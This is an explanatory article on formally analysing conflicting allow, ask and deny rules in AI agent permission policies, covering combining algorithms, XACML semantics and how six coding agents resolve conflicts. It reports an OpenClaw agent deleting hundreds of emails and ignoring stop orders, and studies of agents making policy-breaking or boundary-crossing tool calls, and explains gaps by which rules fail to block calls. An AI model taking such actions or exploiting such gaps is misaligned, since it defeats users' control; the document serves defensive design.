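# Formally verifying conflicting allow and deny rules in agent permission policies

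## What is an agent permission policy, and when do its rules conflict?

An agent permission policy is a set of rules that decides which actions an AI agent may take on its own, which need a person's approval and which it may not take. An AI agent here is a language model that can use programs, called tools, to run shell commands, read and edit files, send email or move money. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode read their rules from settings files. A typical file allows routine commands, blocks a few dangerous ones and makes the agent ask before running the rest.

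Rules in such a file often overlap. One rule may allow every command of the version-control program git while another denies `git push`, which publishes code to a server. A request to push then matches both rules, and the outcome depends on how the system resolves the conflict. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what the whole policy allows, including where its rules overlap.

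### How a tool call reaches the outside world

A language model cannot run anything by itself. In Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works* explains that the developer lists the available tools and the form of their inputs. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives its arguments. The developer's code runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which either makes another request or stops. For example, to find the state of a repository, a coding agent makes a call to its shell tool with the argument `git status`, and nothing happens on the computer until the surrounding program runs that command.

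*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for restricting what agents can do. It writes a tool call as t(v₁, …, vₙ), where t is the tool's name and v₁, …, vₙ are the values of its arguments. The system adds one step to the agent's loop, in which a deterministic program checks each call against the current policy before the environment executes it. Permitted calls go through unchanged. If a call is forbidden, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can try another way to finish the task. The system does not change the model or the rest of the agent.

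Tool calls suit this kind of check because all of an agent's external effects pass through them, and a name with typed arguments is far easier to inspect than free-form reasoning. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two Amazon Web Services scientists, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. The model can hallucinate a harmful action or follow a command an attacker has hidden in an email or web page (prompt injection). The control therefore belongs in the program that carries out the model's requests.

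Such a component has an older name in computer security, the reference monitor. According to Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati's *Access Control*, it must intercept every request, resist tampering, occupy a confined part of the system and be small enough for rigorous verification. Intercepting every request is difficult with agents because some tools, such as Anthropic's own web search, run on the model provider's servers. The search has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the response, so a check in that program comes too late, and the developer must instead decide whether to enable the tool. Rules at this layer also govern tool calls, not the processes those calls start, as *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, points out.

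The checking program can also act earlier, by leaving a forbidden tool off the list that the model receives. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) does this and also checks each call before it reaches the tool, because a manipulated model may try to call a tool that wasn't on its list.

### Enforced rules and instructions in a prompt

People also restrict agents by telling them what not to do, either in the prompt or in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent reads along with the project. These instructions affect which calls the model is likely to make, but not the program that decides whether to run them. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its manual for Claude Code, according to which the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries.

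In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost part of an inbox because of this difference. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to the account that the developer Simon Willison reproduced. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that the agent had to compact its history, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version that left out the instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and carried on while Yue typed orders to stop, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Compaction could not have removed a deny rule on the delete operation, because the rule would have been outside the conversation.

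Controlled tests support the same conclusion, although the size of the gap varies widely. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put an airline's written policy in the prompt of a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model and had it serve simulated customers. Of the 353 calls that changed a booking or other record, 234 (66.3 percent) broke the policy. Under a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation, the figure is 36.8 percent. When a deterministic program checked each call against rules compiled from the same policy, 3 of 116 such calls broke the policy. Uppala gave three small models an explicit list of permitted tools and a set of adversarial tasks, and they still chose forbidden tools in 4.0 to 37.0 percent of cases. The set-up forced them to choose a tool every time, which probably raised the figures.

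In some tests, agents rarely try to cross a boundary. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) ran four current coding agents and presented three of them with temptations such as a destructive shortcut or an instruction planted in a file. In 90 steps behind an enforcing gate, the agents made 5 attempts to cross a boundary, 3 without a written rules file and 2 with one, and the gate blocked all 5. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file changed the agents' behaviour, but the gate's effect did not depend on that behaviour.

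### The parts of a policy

A rule has a condition and an effect, which is allow, ask or deny. Some policy languages use permit and forbid instead of allow and deny. The condition names a tool and restricts its arguments, and the rule matches any call that uses that tool with arguments that satisfy the restriction. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a simple format in which each rule has an action such as `shell` or `read`, a resource such as a command or a file path, and an effect. Allow lets the operation continue without a prompt, deny blocks it, and ask pauses it until someone decides.

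A list of rules alone does not decide every call. Some calls match no rule, so the policy needs a default decision. Progent blocks these calls, whereas OpenCode asks the user. Other calls match several rules, so the policy also needs a conflict rule, a procedure that turns the matching rules into one decision. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to the access-control standard XACML, calls this procedure a combining algorithm and makes it part of the definition of a policy. By that definition, the same list of rules with two different combining algorithms is two different policies.

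Let P stand for the rules, the default decision and the conflict rule together, and P(c) for the resulting decision on a call c. The allowed set is then

A(P) = { c : P(c) = allow },

all the calls that run without a person's approval. The notation comes from Shi and colleagues. A call that ends in ask lies outside A(P), even if the person at the keyboard then says yes. For a shell tool the allowed set usually has no end, because every distinct command text is a separate call.

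A conflict is a call that two rules with different effects both match. Two rules conflict with each other if at least one such call exists:

effect(R) ≠ effect(R′), and there is a call c that R matches and R′ matches.

Two rules can conflict over a call that nobody ever makes. The default decision can't conflict with a rule, because it applies only when no rule matches. OpenCode's stated default is "ask", but every agent in it starts with a catch-all rule that allows all actions on all resources. The default therefore never applies, and any deny rule that a user adds conflicts with the catch-all.

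### Five rules and six calls

Consider an agent that helps to maintain a software project. It may use git freely but may not publish code, except that it may push the branch `docs`, which holds the documentation. It may read any file outside a folder of secrets. Someone has written this down as five rules, in this order, with ask as the default:

| Rule | Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
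| R1 | allow | shell | `git *` |
| R2 | deny | shell | `git push *` |
| R3 | allow | shell | exactly `git push origin docs` |
| R4 | deny | read | `secrets/*` |
| R5 | allow | read | `*` |

The star matches any text, including spaces and slashes. When a star follows a space, the pattern also matches the command with nothing after it, so R2 matches a bare `git push`. Claude Code and OpenCode both treat simple shell patterns this way. Under a stricter reading, only R1 would match the bare command.

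Six calls are enough to bring out the differences between the rules:

| Call | Matching rules | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | R1 | allow |
| `git push origin main` | R1, R2 | allow, deny |
| `git push origin docs` | R1, R2, R3 | allow, deny, allow |
| read `secrets/key` | R4, R5 | deny, allow |
| read `README` | R5 | allow |
| `npm test` | none | default: ask |

Three pairs of rules conflict. R1 and R2 conflict on every push, because any command that matches `git push *` also matches `git *`. R2 and R3 conflict on one command, the push to `docs`. R4 and R5 conflict on every file in the secrets folder. R1 and R3 also overlap, but they don't conflict because both are allow rules.

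Half of the calls have a clear outcome. `git status` and reading `README` are allowed, and `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, needs approval. The outcomes for the two pushes and `secrets/key` depend on the conflict rule, which the table doesn't specify.

### Why people write overlapping rules

The three conflicts in the example are intentional. Each comes from a broad rule with an exception, and R3 is an exception to an exception. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati show why this is useful with a group of one thousand users, all of whom should have access except Bob. An administrator who can write only allow rules needs 999 of them, one for each member other than Bob, but one who can also write deny rules needs only two, one allowing the group and one denying Bob. Without deny rules, the git example would need a separate allow rule for each git subcommand other than push, and the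 policy's default would apply to any subcommand added in a later release.

Working configurations also combine broad rules with exceptions that overlap them. The instructor of the UT Austin course shows students a personal settings file that allows every shell command and then denies about twenty dangerous ones, including forced pushes and deletion of the home directory. Each deny rule deliberately overlaps the broad allow rule, though the slides advise students not to start with such a permissive file. By default, OpenCode allows all reads but asks before reading files whose names end in `.env` or contain `.env.`, which often hold passwords. It then makes an exception for `.env.example`, which it allows without asking.

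An author can sometimes avoid the overlap by writing the exception into the rule's condition. In an example from AWS scientists, a single rule permits bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products, so no separate deny rule is needed. This works as long as one author knows all the exceptions. In Claude Code, a team can share permission settings across an organisation and each developer can add more, so the person who writes a broad allow rule may never see a deny rule that someone else put in another file.

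Overlap can also be accidental. In another of the AWS examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule forbids every refund that the first permits, which is unlikely to be what anyone wanted. By the definition above, this is the same kind of conflict as the one between R1 and R2. The definition cannot distinguish a planned exception from a mistake, because that depends on what the author intended.

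Written instructions can also conflict, and which one is followed then depends on the model. Dhuri's rules file told agents to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and also to do exactly what the task asked. These instructions conflicted on tasks that did not ask for the keys. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. A permission policy resolves such conflicts by a fixed procedure, which returns the same decision for the same call whichever model made it.

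That regularity makes proof possible. Testing the example policy on the six calls shows how it handles only those six, out of an unlimited number of possible commands. Formal verification covers every possible call. Given a statement such as "A(P) contains no push other than `git push origin docs`", the analysis either proves it or returns a counterexample, a specific call that violates it.

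## How does the rule for settling conflicts change what an agent may do?

Three of the six example calls still have no decision: the push to `main`, the push to `docs` and the read of `secrets/key`. Depending on the conflict rule, the same five lines of text can allow any number of them, from none to all three.

### Six conflict rules

Under deny-overrides, one matching deny rule is enough to block a call, and under permit-overrides, one matching allow rule is enough to let it run. The order of the rules doesn't matter in either case. Under first-applicable, the first matching rule in the list decides. Under last-match, the last matching rule decides, so later rules can override earlier ones. Under most-specific-wins, the matching rule with the narrowest condition decides. Under numeric priority, the policy's author gives each rule a number, and the matching rule with the highest number decides.

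The two override rules have short formulas. Let M(R) be the set of calls that a rule R matches. Let L be the union of these sets over all allow rules, and D the union over all deny rules. If the policy has no ask rules and its default is deny or ask, then

- deny-overrides: A(P) = L ∖ D
- permit-overrides: A(P) = L

where L ∖ D means the calls in L that are not in D. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, in *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control Models*, derived formulas of this kind in 2021 by starting from the default, which has the lowest priority, and then applying the rules in increasing order of priority. Their method also explains why D is missing from the second formula. If the default is deny and allow rules always win, a deny rule can block only calls that the default would have blocked anyway. With ask as the default, a deny rule still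 does something, because it turns some prompts into refusals, but it cannot take a call out of the allowed set.

Let C be the set of all calls, D the calls that match a deny rule, and L the calls that match an allow rule. If the default is allow, the agent may make the calls in C ∖ D under deny-overrides and those in (C ∖ D) ∪ L under permit-overrides. The allow rules therefore have no effect under deny-overrides.

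First-applicable needs a recursive definition. Number the rules R₁ to Rₙ from the top, and let Aᵢ be the set of calls that the rules from Rᵢ downwards would allow on their own. Below the last rule only the default remains, so Aₙ₊₁ = ∅ if the default is deny or ask. Then

- Aᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁ ∪ M(Rᵢ) if Rᵢ is an allow rule
- Aᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁ ∖ M(Rᵢ) if Rᵢ is a deny rule

and A(P) = A₁. The calculation runs from the bottom of the list to the top, so that each rule overwrites the results of the rules below it. Take the shell rules of the example. R3 adds the push to `docs`, R2 removes every push, and R1 adds every git command, including all pushes. R2 and R3 are shadowed, meaning that they never decide any call because another rule always decides first. Last-match uses the same two steps but runs from the top of the list to the bottom.

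Most-specific-wins requires a definition of "narrower". A natural definition is that R is narrower than R′ if R′ matches every call that R matches and at least one other. This settles every conflict in the example because the conditions are nested, with R3 inside R2, R2 inside R1, and R4 inside R5. But conditions can overlap without being nested. The patterns `git push *` and `* --force` both match `git push --force`, and each also matches commands that the other does not. Neither is narrower, so the system needs another rule to break ties, such as deny wins. Numeric priority also needs a tie-breaking rule when two rules share a number.

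The conflict rules give these results on the three open calls:

| Conflict rule | `git push origin main` | `git push origin docs` | read `secrets/key` |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | deny | deny | deny |
| permit-overrides | allow | allow | allow |
| first-applicable | allow | allow | deny |
| last-match | deny | allow | allow |
| most-specific-wins | deny | allow | deny |
| numeric priority | depends on the numbers | depends on the numbers | depends on the numbers |

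The policy's author wanted deny, allow, deny, and only most-specific-wins produces that from the file as written. First-applicable produces it if the shell rules are in the order R3, R2, R1, and last-match does if R5 moves above R4. Suitable priority numbers also work, such as 3 for R3, 2 for R2 and R4, and 1 for R1 and R5. Reordering doesn't help under deny-overrides, which blocks a push the author meant to allow, or under permit-overrides, which lets the agent publish to `main` and read the secrets.

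First-applicable can reproduce most of the other conflict rules if the list is in the right order. Putting all deny rules at the top gives the same results as deny-overrides, and putting all allow rules at the top gives the same results as permit-overrides. Reversing a last-match list turns it into a first-applicable one, as does sorting a list with numeric priorities by number. Placing narrower rules higher reproduces most-specific-wins, as long as overlapping conditions are always nested. A tool that can analyse first-applicable lists can therefore handle nearly all of these policies.

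### What an edit can do

Under deny-overrides, adding an allow rule R changes the allowed set from L ∖ D to (L ∪ M(R)) ∖ D. Every newly allowed call lies outside D, so no allow rule, however broad, can permit a call that a deny rule matches. Adding a deny rule can only shrink the allowed set. Deleting a deny rule or narrowing its condition is riskier, because it allows every call that an allow rule matches and that no deny rule matches any longer. Deleting R2 from the example would allow every push.

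Under permit-overrides, the risk comes from adding rules. One new rule that allows all shell commands lets the agent run any of them, even if other rules deny them. Deleting a deny rule does not change which actions are allowed.

With ordered rules, adding an allow rule still never removes a call from the allowed set, and adding a deny rule never adds one, because neither step of the recursion shrinks Aᵢ when Aᵢ₊₁ grows. The size of the change depends on the new rule's position. Suppose the author adds a rule that denies reading `*.pem` files, which often hold private keys. In a first-applicable list, the rule blocks these files if it is above R5 but does nothing if it is below, because R5 already matches every read. Moving an existing rule can enlarge or shrink the allowed set. For example, swapping R4 and R5 exposes the secrets folder, although the file still contains the same rules.

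Under most-specific-wins, widening a deny rule can allow calls that were previously blocked. Suppose a policy allows `git push origin *` and denies `git push origin main`. The deny rule is narrower, so it blocks pushes to `main`. If an administrator tries to make the policy stricter by widening the deny rule to `git push *`, the allow rule becomes the narrower of the two and takes precedence whenever they conflict, so the agent may push to `main`. Under the override rules or in an ordered list, widening a deny rule can only shrink the set of allowed calls or leave it unchanged.

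### Properties of policy languages

In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) proposed formal properties for comparing languages on questions such as how much of a policy someone must read to predict a decision. The first two basic properties are determinism and totality. A language is deterministic if a policy never gives two different decisions on the same request, and total if a policy always gives at least one.

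Their third property, safety, concerns requests that omit information. If request q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more, a safe language grants q only if it also grants q′. They tested this on a simplified version of XACML, with a first-applicable policy that denies doctors access to a log and then permits everyone else. A request that gives the role "doctor" fails, but the same request without the role succeeds, so the language is not safe. They explain that a safe language requires only that requests contain nothing false, while an unsafe one also requires them to be complete. Git commands can omit information in the same way. A deny rule for `git push origin main` does not match a bare `git push`, although that command may also push to `main`, depending on the repository's configuration.

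A policy language has independent composition if a policy's decision on a request depends only on that request and on what each part of the policy decides about it. Simplified XACML has this property under deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable, so a reader can check how each part handles a call and combine the results. Some logic-based languages lack this property. In Lithium, which uses first-order logic, one rule may let students read a log and another may let non-students read it. If a request doesn't say whether the person is a student, neither rule applies on its own, but together they imply permission.

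Most-specific-wins fails the same test if each rule counts as a part. On a push to `main`, a broad allow rule for `git *` returns allow and a deny rule for `git push *` returns deny, and the deny rule wins because it is more specific. If the allow rule instead covers exactly `git push origin main`, the two rules still return allow and deny, but the allow rule wins. A reader therefore has to compare the rules' conditions as well as their decisions to work out the result.

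The last property, monotonicity, means that adding a part to a policy never turns a granted request into a refused one. Permit-overrides is monotonic, but deny-overrides and first-applicable are not, because a new deny rule can take permission away. This is hardly a defect in an agent policy, since that is what deny rules are for. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi present the properties as ones that describe a language and may or may not suit a given use, and they had not yet tested whether any of them helps people understand policies. They do note a trade-off, since one way to make XACML safe is to remove deny rules altogether.

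### Rules that do not apply and rules that fail

The system may be unable to tell whether a rule matches. The rule may depend on a fact that the request leaves out or that a database fails to supply, or its condition may contain an error such as a division by zero. Besides Permit and Deny, XACML can return NotApplicable, when no rule matched, or Indeterminate, when an error prevented a decision.

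If a deny rule fails to evaluate, its result could only have been Deny or NotApplicable, because the rule's effect is known. XACML 3.0 records this by splitting its error result, Indeterminate, into three values: Indeterminate{D} if the result could have been Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} if it could have been Permit but not Deny, and Indeterminate{DP} if either was possible. According to a draft explanation on the OASIS committee's mailing list, the extra values let the system ignore an error that could not have affected the final decision.

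Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, turned the standard's prose into arithmetic. They write each outcome as a pair of numbers, one for deny and one for permit, where 1 means that the effect applies, ½ that it might apply and 0 that it does not:

| Outcome | [deny, permit] |
|---|---|
| Deny | [1, 0] |
| Permit | [0, 1] |
| NotApplicable | [0, 0] |
| Indeterminate{D} | [½, 0] |
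| Indeterminate{P} | [0, ½] |
| Indeterminate{DP} | [½, ½] |

Permit-overrides combines several outcomes by taking the largest deny number and the largest permit number. If the resulting permit number is 1, the result is Permit. If it is ½ and the deny number is above 0, the result is Indeterminate{DP}. Otherwise the result is the pair of largest numbers. Deny-overrides works the same way with the two numbers swapped. Under first-applicable, the first rule that returns anything other than NotApplicable decides the result, and if that rule fails, the whole policy fails.

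Consider an agent with two rules, one that allows every git command and one that denies pushing while the current branch is `main`. The agent tries to push, and the lookup of the current branch fails. The allow rule returns Permit and the deny rule Indeterminate{D}. The algorithms in the OASIS draft, ACAL, then give these results:

| Combining algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| deny-overrides | Indeterminate{DP} |
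| permit-overrides | Permit |
| first-applicable, deny rule first | Indeterminate |
| first-applicable, allow rule first | Permit |
| deny-unless-permit | Permit |
| permit-unless-deny | Permit |

Four of the six rows allow the push even though the branch is unknown. The other two leave the decision to the program that enforces the policy. XACML 2.0 defined three kinds of enforcing program. One treats Indeterminate and NotApplicable as Deny, another treats both as Permit, and the standard leaves the third's behaviour undefined. The same policy could therefore block a call in one installation and allow it in another.

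The deny-unless-permit algorithm closes this gap. It returns Permit if any part returns Permit and Deny otherwise, so it never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. In a conflict it behaves like permit-overrides, and in the example it allows the push. OASIS recommends it mainly for the top level of a policy, where it can enclose a deny-overrides policy that holds the actual rules. When the lookup fails, the inner policy returns Indeterminate{DP} for the push, and the outer algorithm returns Deny because no part returned Permit. If the outer algorithm were permit-unless-deny, it would return Permit.

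XACML 2.0 had only one Indeterminate value, which led to odd results. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which deny-overrides combines two policies. The first contains a deny rule that does not apply and an allow rule that produces an error. The second permits the request. Since no deny rule applies, the request should be permitted whether or not the failed allow rule would have matched. XACML 2.0 denied it because deny-overrides treated every error as Deny when combining policies. Li and colleagues proposed treating an error as uncertainty over a set of possible outcomes. *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams) reports that XACML 3.0 adopted this approach. In the pair notation, the first policy now returns [0, ½] and the second [0, 1], which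 combine to Permit.

Under first-applicable, however, the ACAL draft still returns Indeterminate when an allow rule fails and the next rule in the list allows the call. Li and colleagues argue that the call should run, since it would be allowed whether or not the failed rule would have applied. For a permission policy, returning Indeterminate errs on the side of safety, but it blocks or queries some harmless calls.

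### New algorithms, and when two of them agree

Li and colleagues describe several sensible ways of combining decisions that the standard algorithms do not cover. Weak consensus permits a request if some parts permit it and none denies it, and reports a conflict if the parts disagree. Strong consensus requires every part to permit the request, so a part that does not apply prevents agreement. Weak majority permits a request if more parts permit it than deny it. On the example policy, with each rule as one part, weak consensus allows `git status` and reports a conflict for all three open calls. Strong consensus does not even allow `git status`, because only R1 applies to it. Weak majority allows the push to `docs` by two votes to one and has a tie on the push to `main`. Duplicate rules can change the result under weak majority, but never under deny-overrides. For example, if someone pastes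 R2 into the file a second time, the vote on `docs` becomes a tie.

XACML permits custom algorithms but offers no formal language for writing them, so programmers must build each one into every system that uses it. Li and colleagues designed such a language, PCL. The user specifies how to combine two decisions, and the system extends this to any number of decisions by running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the decisions one after another. PCL can express all the XACML algorithms and both kinds of consensus, but not majority voting, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count arbitrarily many votes.

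Crampton and Williams asked how many different algorithms XACML really contains. They found that deny-overrides and permit-overrides, together with rules that always permit or always deny, are enough to build the other rule-combining algorithms, including first-applicable:

r first-applicable r′ = r permit-overrides (r deny-overrides r′)

The equation can be checked in three cases. If r permits, the outer permit-overrides returns Permit. If r denies, the expression in brackets is Deny and so is the result. If r does not apply, only r′ is left. The equation is surprising because the left-hand side depends on the order of the rules, while neither operation on the right does. The right-hand side as a whole still depends on order because r appears in it twice.

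They also proved that XACML's standard algorithms cannot express some useful combinations of policies. Suppose that a company policy and a project policy must both apply before an agent may act, and that otherwise the result should be NotApplicable. No combination of the standard algorithms can do this, because when only one policy applies, they all return that policy's decision. A call that the project policy allows and the company policy does not cover will therefore run. They propose three different basic operators from which a policy author can build every possible combination.

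For a particular policy, the choice of algorithm may make no difference. *Formalizing Semantic Differences Between Combining Algorithms in XACML 3.0 Policies* (Xu, Zhang and Shen, 2015) gives the conditions under which each pair of commonly used algorithms is equivalent. The set formulas imply that, with deny or ask as the default, deny-overrides and permit-overrides allow the same calls exactly when L and D have no call in common. They also imply that first-applicable and deny-overrides allow the same calls unless some call matches an allow rule first and a deny rule later.

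Such results are useful in mutation testing, where a tester puts an error into a policy to see whether the tests catch it. If the tester replaces one algorithm with an equivalent one, no test can fail, and the tester can waste a lot of time looking for a test that does. A test suite of `git status`, reading `README` and `npm test` would pass under all six conflict rules, so it couldn't show which one the system uses.

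### Which policies can move from one form to another

A team that changes to another agent may have to rewrite its policy for a different conflict rule. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, studied when an exact translation exists. They treat a condition as a combination of yes-or-no tests and describe each call by the set of tests it passes. The shell part of the example needs three tests: whether the command is a git command, whether it is a push, and whether it is the push to `docs`. Each of these calls passes one test more than the one before:

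| Call | Tests passed | Intended to run without approval |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | none | no |
| `git status` | git | yes |
| `git push origin main` | git, push | no |
| `git push origin docs` | git, push, docs | yes |

What a policy can express depends on its default, its conflict rule and whether conditions may contain negated tests, such as "is not a push". The paper proves an exact answer for six forms:

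| Form of policy | Allowed sets it can express |
|---|---|
| default deny, permit-overrides, no negation | those where passing more tests never loses permission |
| default allow, deny-overrides, no negation | those where passing more tests never gains permission |
| default deny, deny-overrides, no negation | those that contain every case lying between two allowed cases |
| default allow, permit-overrides, no negation | those that exclude every case lying between two blocked cases |
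| default deny, first-applicable, no negation | all |
| default deny, allow rules only, with negation | all |

The intended decisions in the example run no, yes, no, yes, which rules out the first four forms. For the allowed set, a default of ask counts as deny. No rearrangement could therefore repair the example under deny-overrides. A deny rule that stops the push to `main` can only require tests that this push passes. The push to `docs` passes those tests too, so the rule also stops it. The policy author has to write the exception into the condition of R2, as "a push, but not the push to `docs`". Deny-overrides can handle one layer of exceptions, and it gives the intended decisions for the two read rules, which are a broad permission with one prohibition inside it.

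The last row of the table also implies that deny rules add nothing to what a language can express if it already supports negated conditions. They can still make policies much shorter, as in the earlier example of the group that excludes Bob.

For a policy in either of the two fully expressive forms, deciding whether an equivalent policy exists in any of the other four is co-NP-complete. When no equivalent exists, a short piece of evidence proves it, but nobody knows a method that finds such evidence quickly in every case. For deny-overrides, the evidence is three cases, each passing all the tests that the previous one passes, where the first and third are allowed and the second is not. `git status` and the two pushes are an example. Translation among the four restricted forms can be decided in polynomial time. The difficulty concerns large policies, since twenty tests give only about a million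 combinations and a computer can try them all.

The paper's method for writing an arbitrary policy in first-applicable form uses one rule for every combination of tests, so the translation may be too long to use. Masoumzadeh and colleagues also extend the hardness result to first-applicable policies because these can express the same policies as negation, but they do not show how much a policy may grow in the translation. Their framework does not directly cover last-match or numeric priorities, but it can handle both if the rules are sorted first.

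### Ask as a third outcome

The formal work above has two effects, permit and deny. Agent policies add a third, ask, with the ordering deny < ask < allow. Deny-overrides then generalises to "the strictest matching effect wins", and permit-overrides to "the most lenient matching effect wins". If K is the set of calls that ask rules match, and the default is deny or ask, the strict version gives A(P) = L ∖ (D ∪ K) and the lenient version still gives L. First-applicable and last-match need no new definition, because a single rule decides and its effect can be ask. In the recursion for the allowed set, an ask rule removes calls just as a deny rule does.

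A policy with three outcomes can also be split into two policies with two outcomes each. The first treats every ask as a deny, so it allows only the calls that run without approval. The second treats every ask as an allow, including an ask default, so it allows every call that can run with or without approval. The formulas and analysis methods for two outcomes then apply to each policy.

Under the strict version, changing R2 in the example from deny to ask doesn't change which calls run without approval, because ask still beats allow. But every push can now run if the user approves it. R3 still has no effect, so the user has to confirm pushes to `docs` too. Adding an ask rule can never increase the set of calls that run without approval, but near the top of a first-applicable list, the rule may match calls that a deny rule used to block. Those calls will then run if whoever answers the prompt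 approves them.

Ask is an outcome that the policy's author chooses in advance, unlike Indeterminate, which results from an evaluation error. The program that enforces an agent's policy can also respond to such an error by asking a person to decide.

XACML has no ask effect, but it could imitate one with an obligation, an instruction that the enforcing program must carry out along with the decision. A rule could permit a call and attach an obligation to get a person's approval first. Under permit-overrides, however, the OASIS pseudocode stops at the first Permit, and a system may evaluate the rules in any order, so the resulting list of obligations is not deterministic, according to the specification. If one rule permits a call outright and another permits it with approval, the user may or may not see a prompt. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi had already named XACML with obligations as the only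 nondeterministic policy language they knew of. A separate ask effect, with a fixed rank between deny and allow, avoids the problem.

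## Which rule wins in the agents people use now?

A deny rule overrides an allow rule in four of six current agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Docker Agent (which runs agents that users define in configuration files) and Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft's agent for operating cloud services). Google's Gemini CLI uses priority numbers instead, and OpenCode applies the last matching rule. The six also differ in how they handle ask rules, how they combine rules from several files and which other controls can decide a call.

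These details change often. The vendors' pages are undated, so what follows holds for early December 2026. *Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026) also provides a dated check for Claude Code. It compared a handbook's statements about the product with Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026, at version 2.1.322.

### The six conflict rules

| Agent | Conflict rule | Default decision | Rules from several files |
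|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | depends on the permission mode | count together; a deny in any file holds |
| Codex | strictest matching decision | not stated in OpenAI's *Rules* | count together |
| Gemini CLI | highest priority number | built-in rules allow reads and ask before writes and shell commands | administrator's rules beat the user's, which beat built-in ones |
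| OpenCode | last match | ask, but a built-in first rule allows everything | joined end to end, agent-specific rules last |
| Docker Agent | deny, then allow, then ask | depends on the safety mode | count together |
| Azure SRE Agent | deny, then allow, then ask | run, unless the tool requires approval | global rules can have any effect; rules for one agent or conversation can only allow |

Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, and the first match decides the call, regardless of how specific the rules are. In an example from Anthropic, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command.

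Codex settles conflicts the same way. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it applies the strictest matching decision, with `forbidden` above `prompt` and `prompt` above `allow`. These rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. An `allow` rule therefore also removes those limits for the commands it matches.

Docker's *Permissions* and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* put allow ahead of ask, so an ask rule affects only calls that no allow rule matches. With L, D and K again standing for the calls that allow, deny and ask rules match, the allow rules let through

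- L ∖ (D ∪ K) in Claude Code and Codex
- L ∖ D in Docker Agent and Azure SRE Agent

Under Microsoft's order, a user can add an allow rule to one conversation to skip approval for a tool they have already checked. Such a rule cannot override a global deny, but any user can use one to override an administrator's ask rule.

In Gemini CLI, the author gives each rule a priority from 0 to 999. Google's *Policy engine* gives the formula

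final priority = tier base + priority / 1000

where the base is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for the user's rules and 5 for the administrator's. The fraction is always below 1, so every rule in a higher tier outranks every rule in a lower one. An administrator's allow rule beats a user's deny rule, whatever number the user chose. In Claude Code, by contrast, no allow rule in any file can lift a deny. Google does not document what happens when two matching rules have the same number.

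In OpenCode, an agent-specific allow rule can override a global deny because of how the program joins rule lists. An organisation can prevent this by writing a separate list of what OpenCode calls policies. The program checks these after the rules, and they can turn any decision into a deny but never grant access.

Claude Code combines the rules from all settings files, except when managed settings come from more than one source. An organisation can deliver these settings, which rank above users' own, through a server, device-management software or a file on disk. According to Soldani, Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked managed source that sets at least one policy key and ignores the others without warning, so a deny rule in one of those has no effect. It therefore picks among managed sources on a first-applicable basis, even though it resolves conflicts between rules deny-first.

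A single call can also have several parts. When a patch changes several files, OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each file and applies the strictest result. Claude Code and Codex split a simple chain such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into its commands, and an allow rule for `git add` does not cover `rm -rf /`. An exact model of these agents therefore needs one method for resolving conflicts between rules and another for combining the results for each part of a call.

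### The same three rules in each agent

R1 allows git, R2 denies pushes and R3 allows the push to `docs`. Each rule needs only small changes to fit each agent's syntax. R2 is `Bash(git push *)` in Claude Code's deny list, `prefix_rule(pattern=["git", "push"], decision="forbidden")` in Codex, `shell:cmd=git push*` in Docker Agent's deny list and `bash(git push *)` in Azure SRE Agent's global deny rules. Gemini CLI also needs priority numbers, such as 1 for R1, 2 for R2 and 3 for R3. The results in the table apply when no hook intervenes, and the last two columns show what happens if R2 is an ask rule instead.

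| Agent | Push to `main` | Push to `docs` | `main`, if R2 asks | `docs`, if R2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny | deny | ask | ask |
| Codex | deny | deny | ask | ask |
| Gemini CLI | deny | allow | ask | allow |
| OpenCode | deny | allow | ask | allow |
| Docker Agent | deny | deny | allow | allow |
| Azure SRE Agent | deny | deny | allow | allow |

Only Gemini CLI and OpenCode give the decisions the author wanted. The four deny-first agents agree as long as R2 is a deny rule. If R2 is an ask rule, Claude Code and Codex ask about every push. Docker Agent and Azure SRE Agent publish to `main` without asking, because R1 matches every push and they apply allow rules before ask rules.

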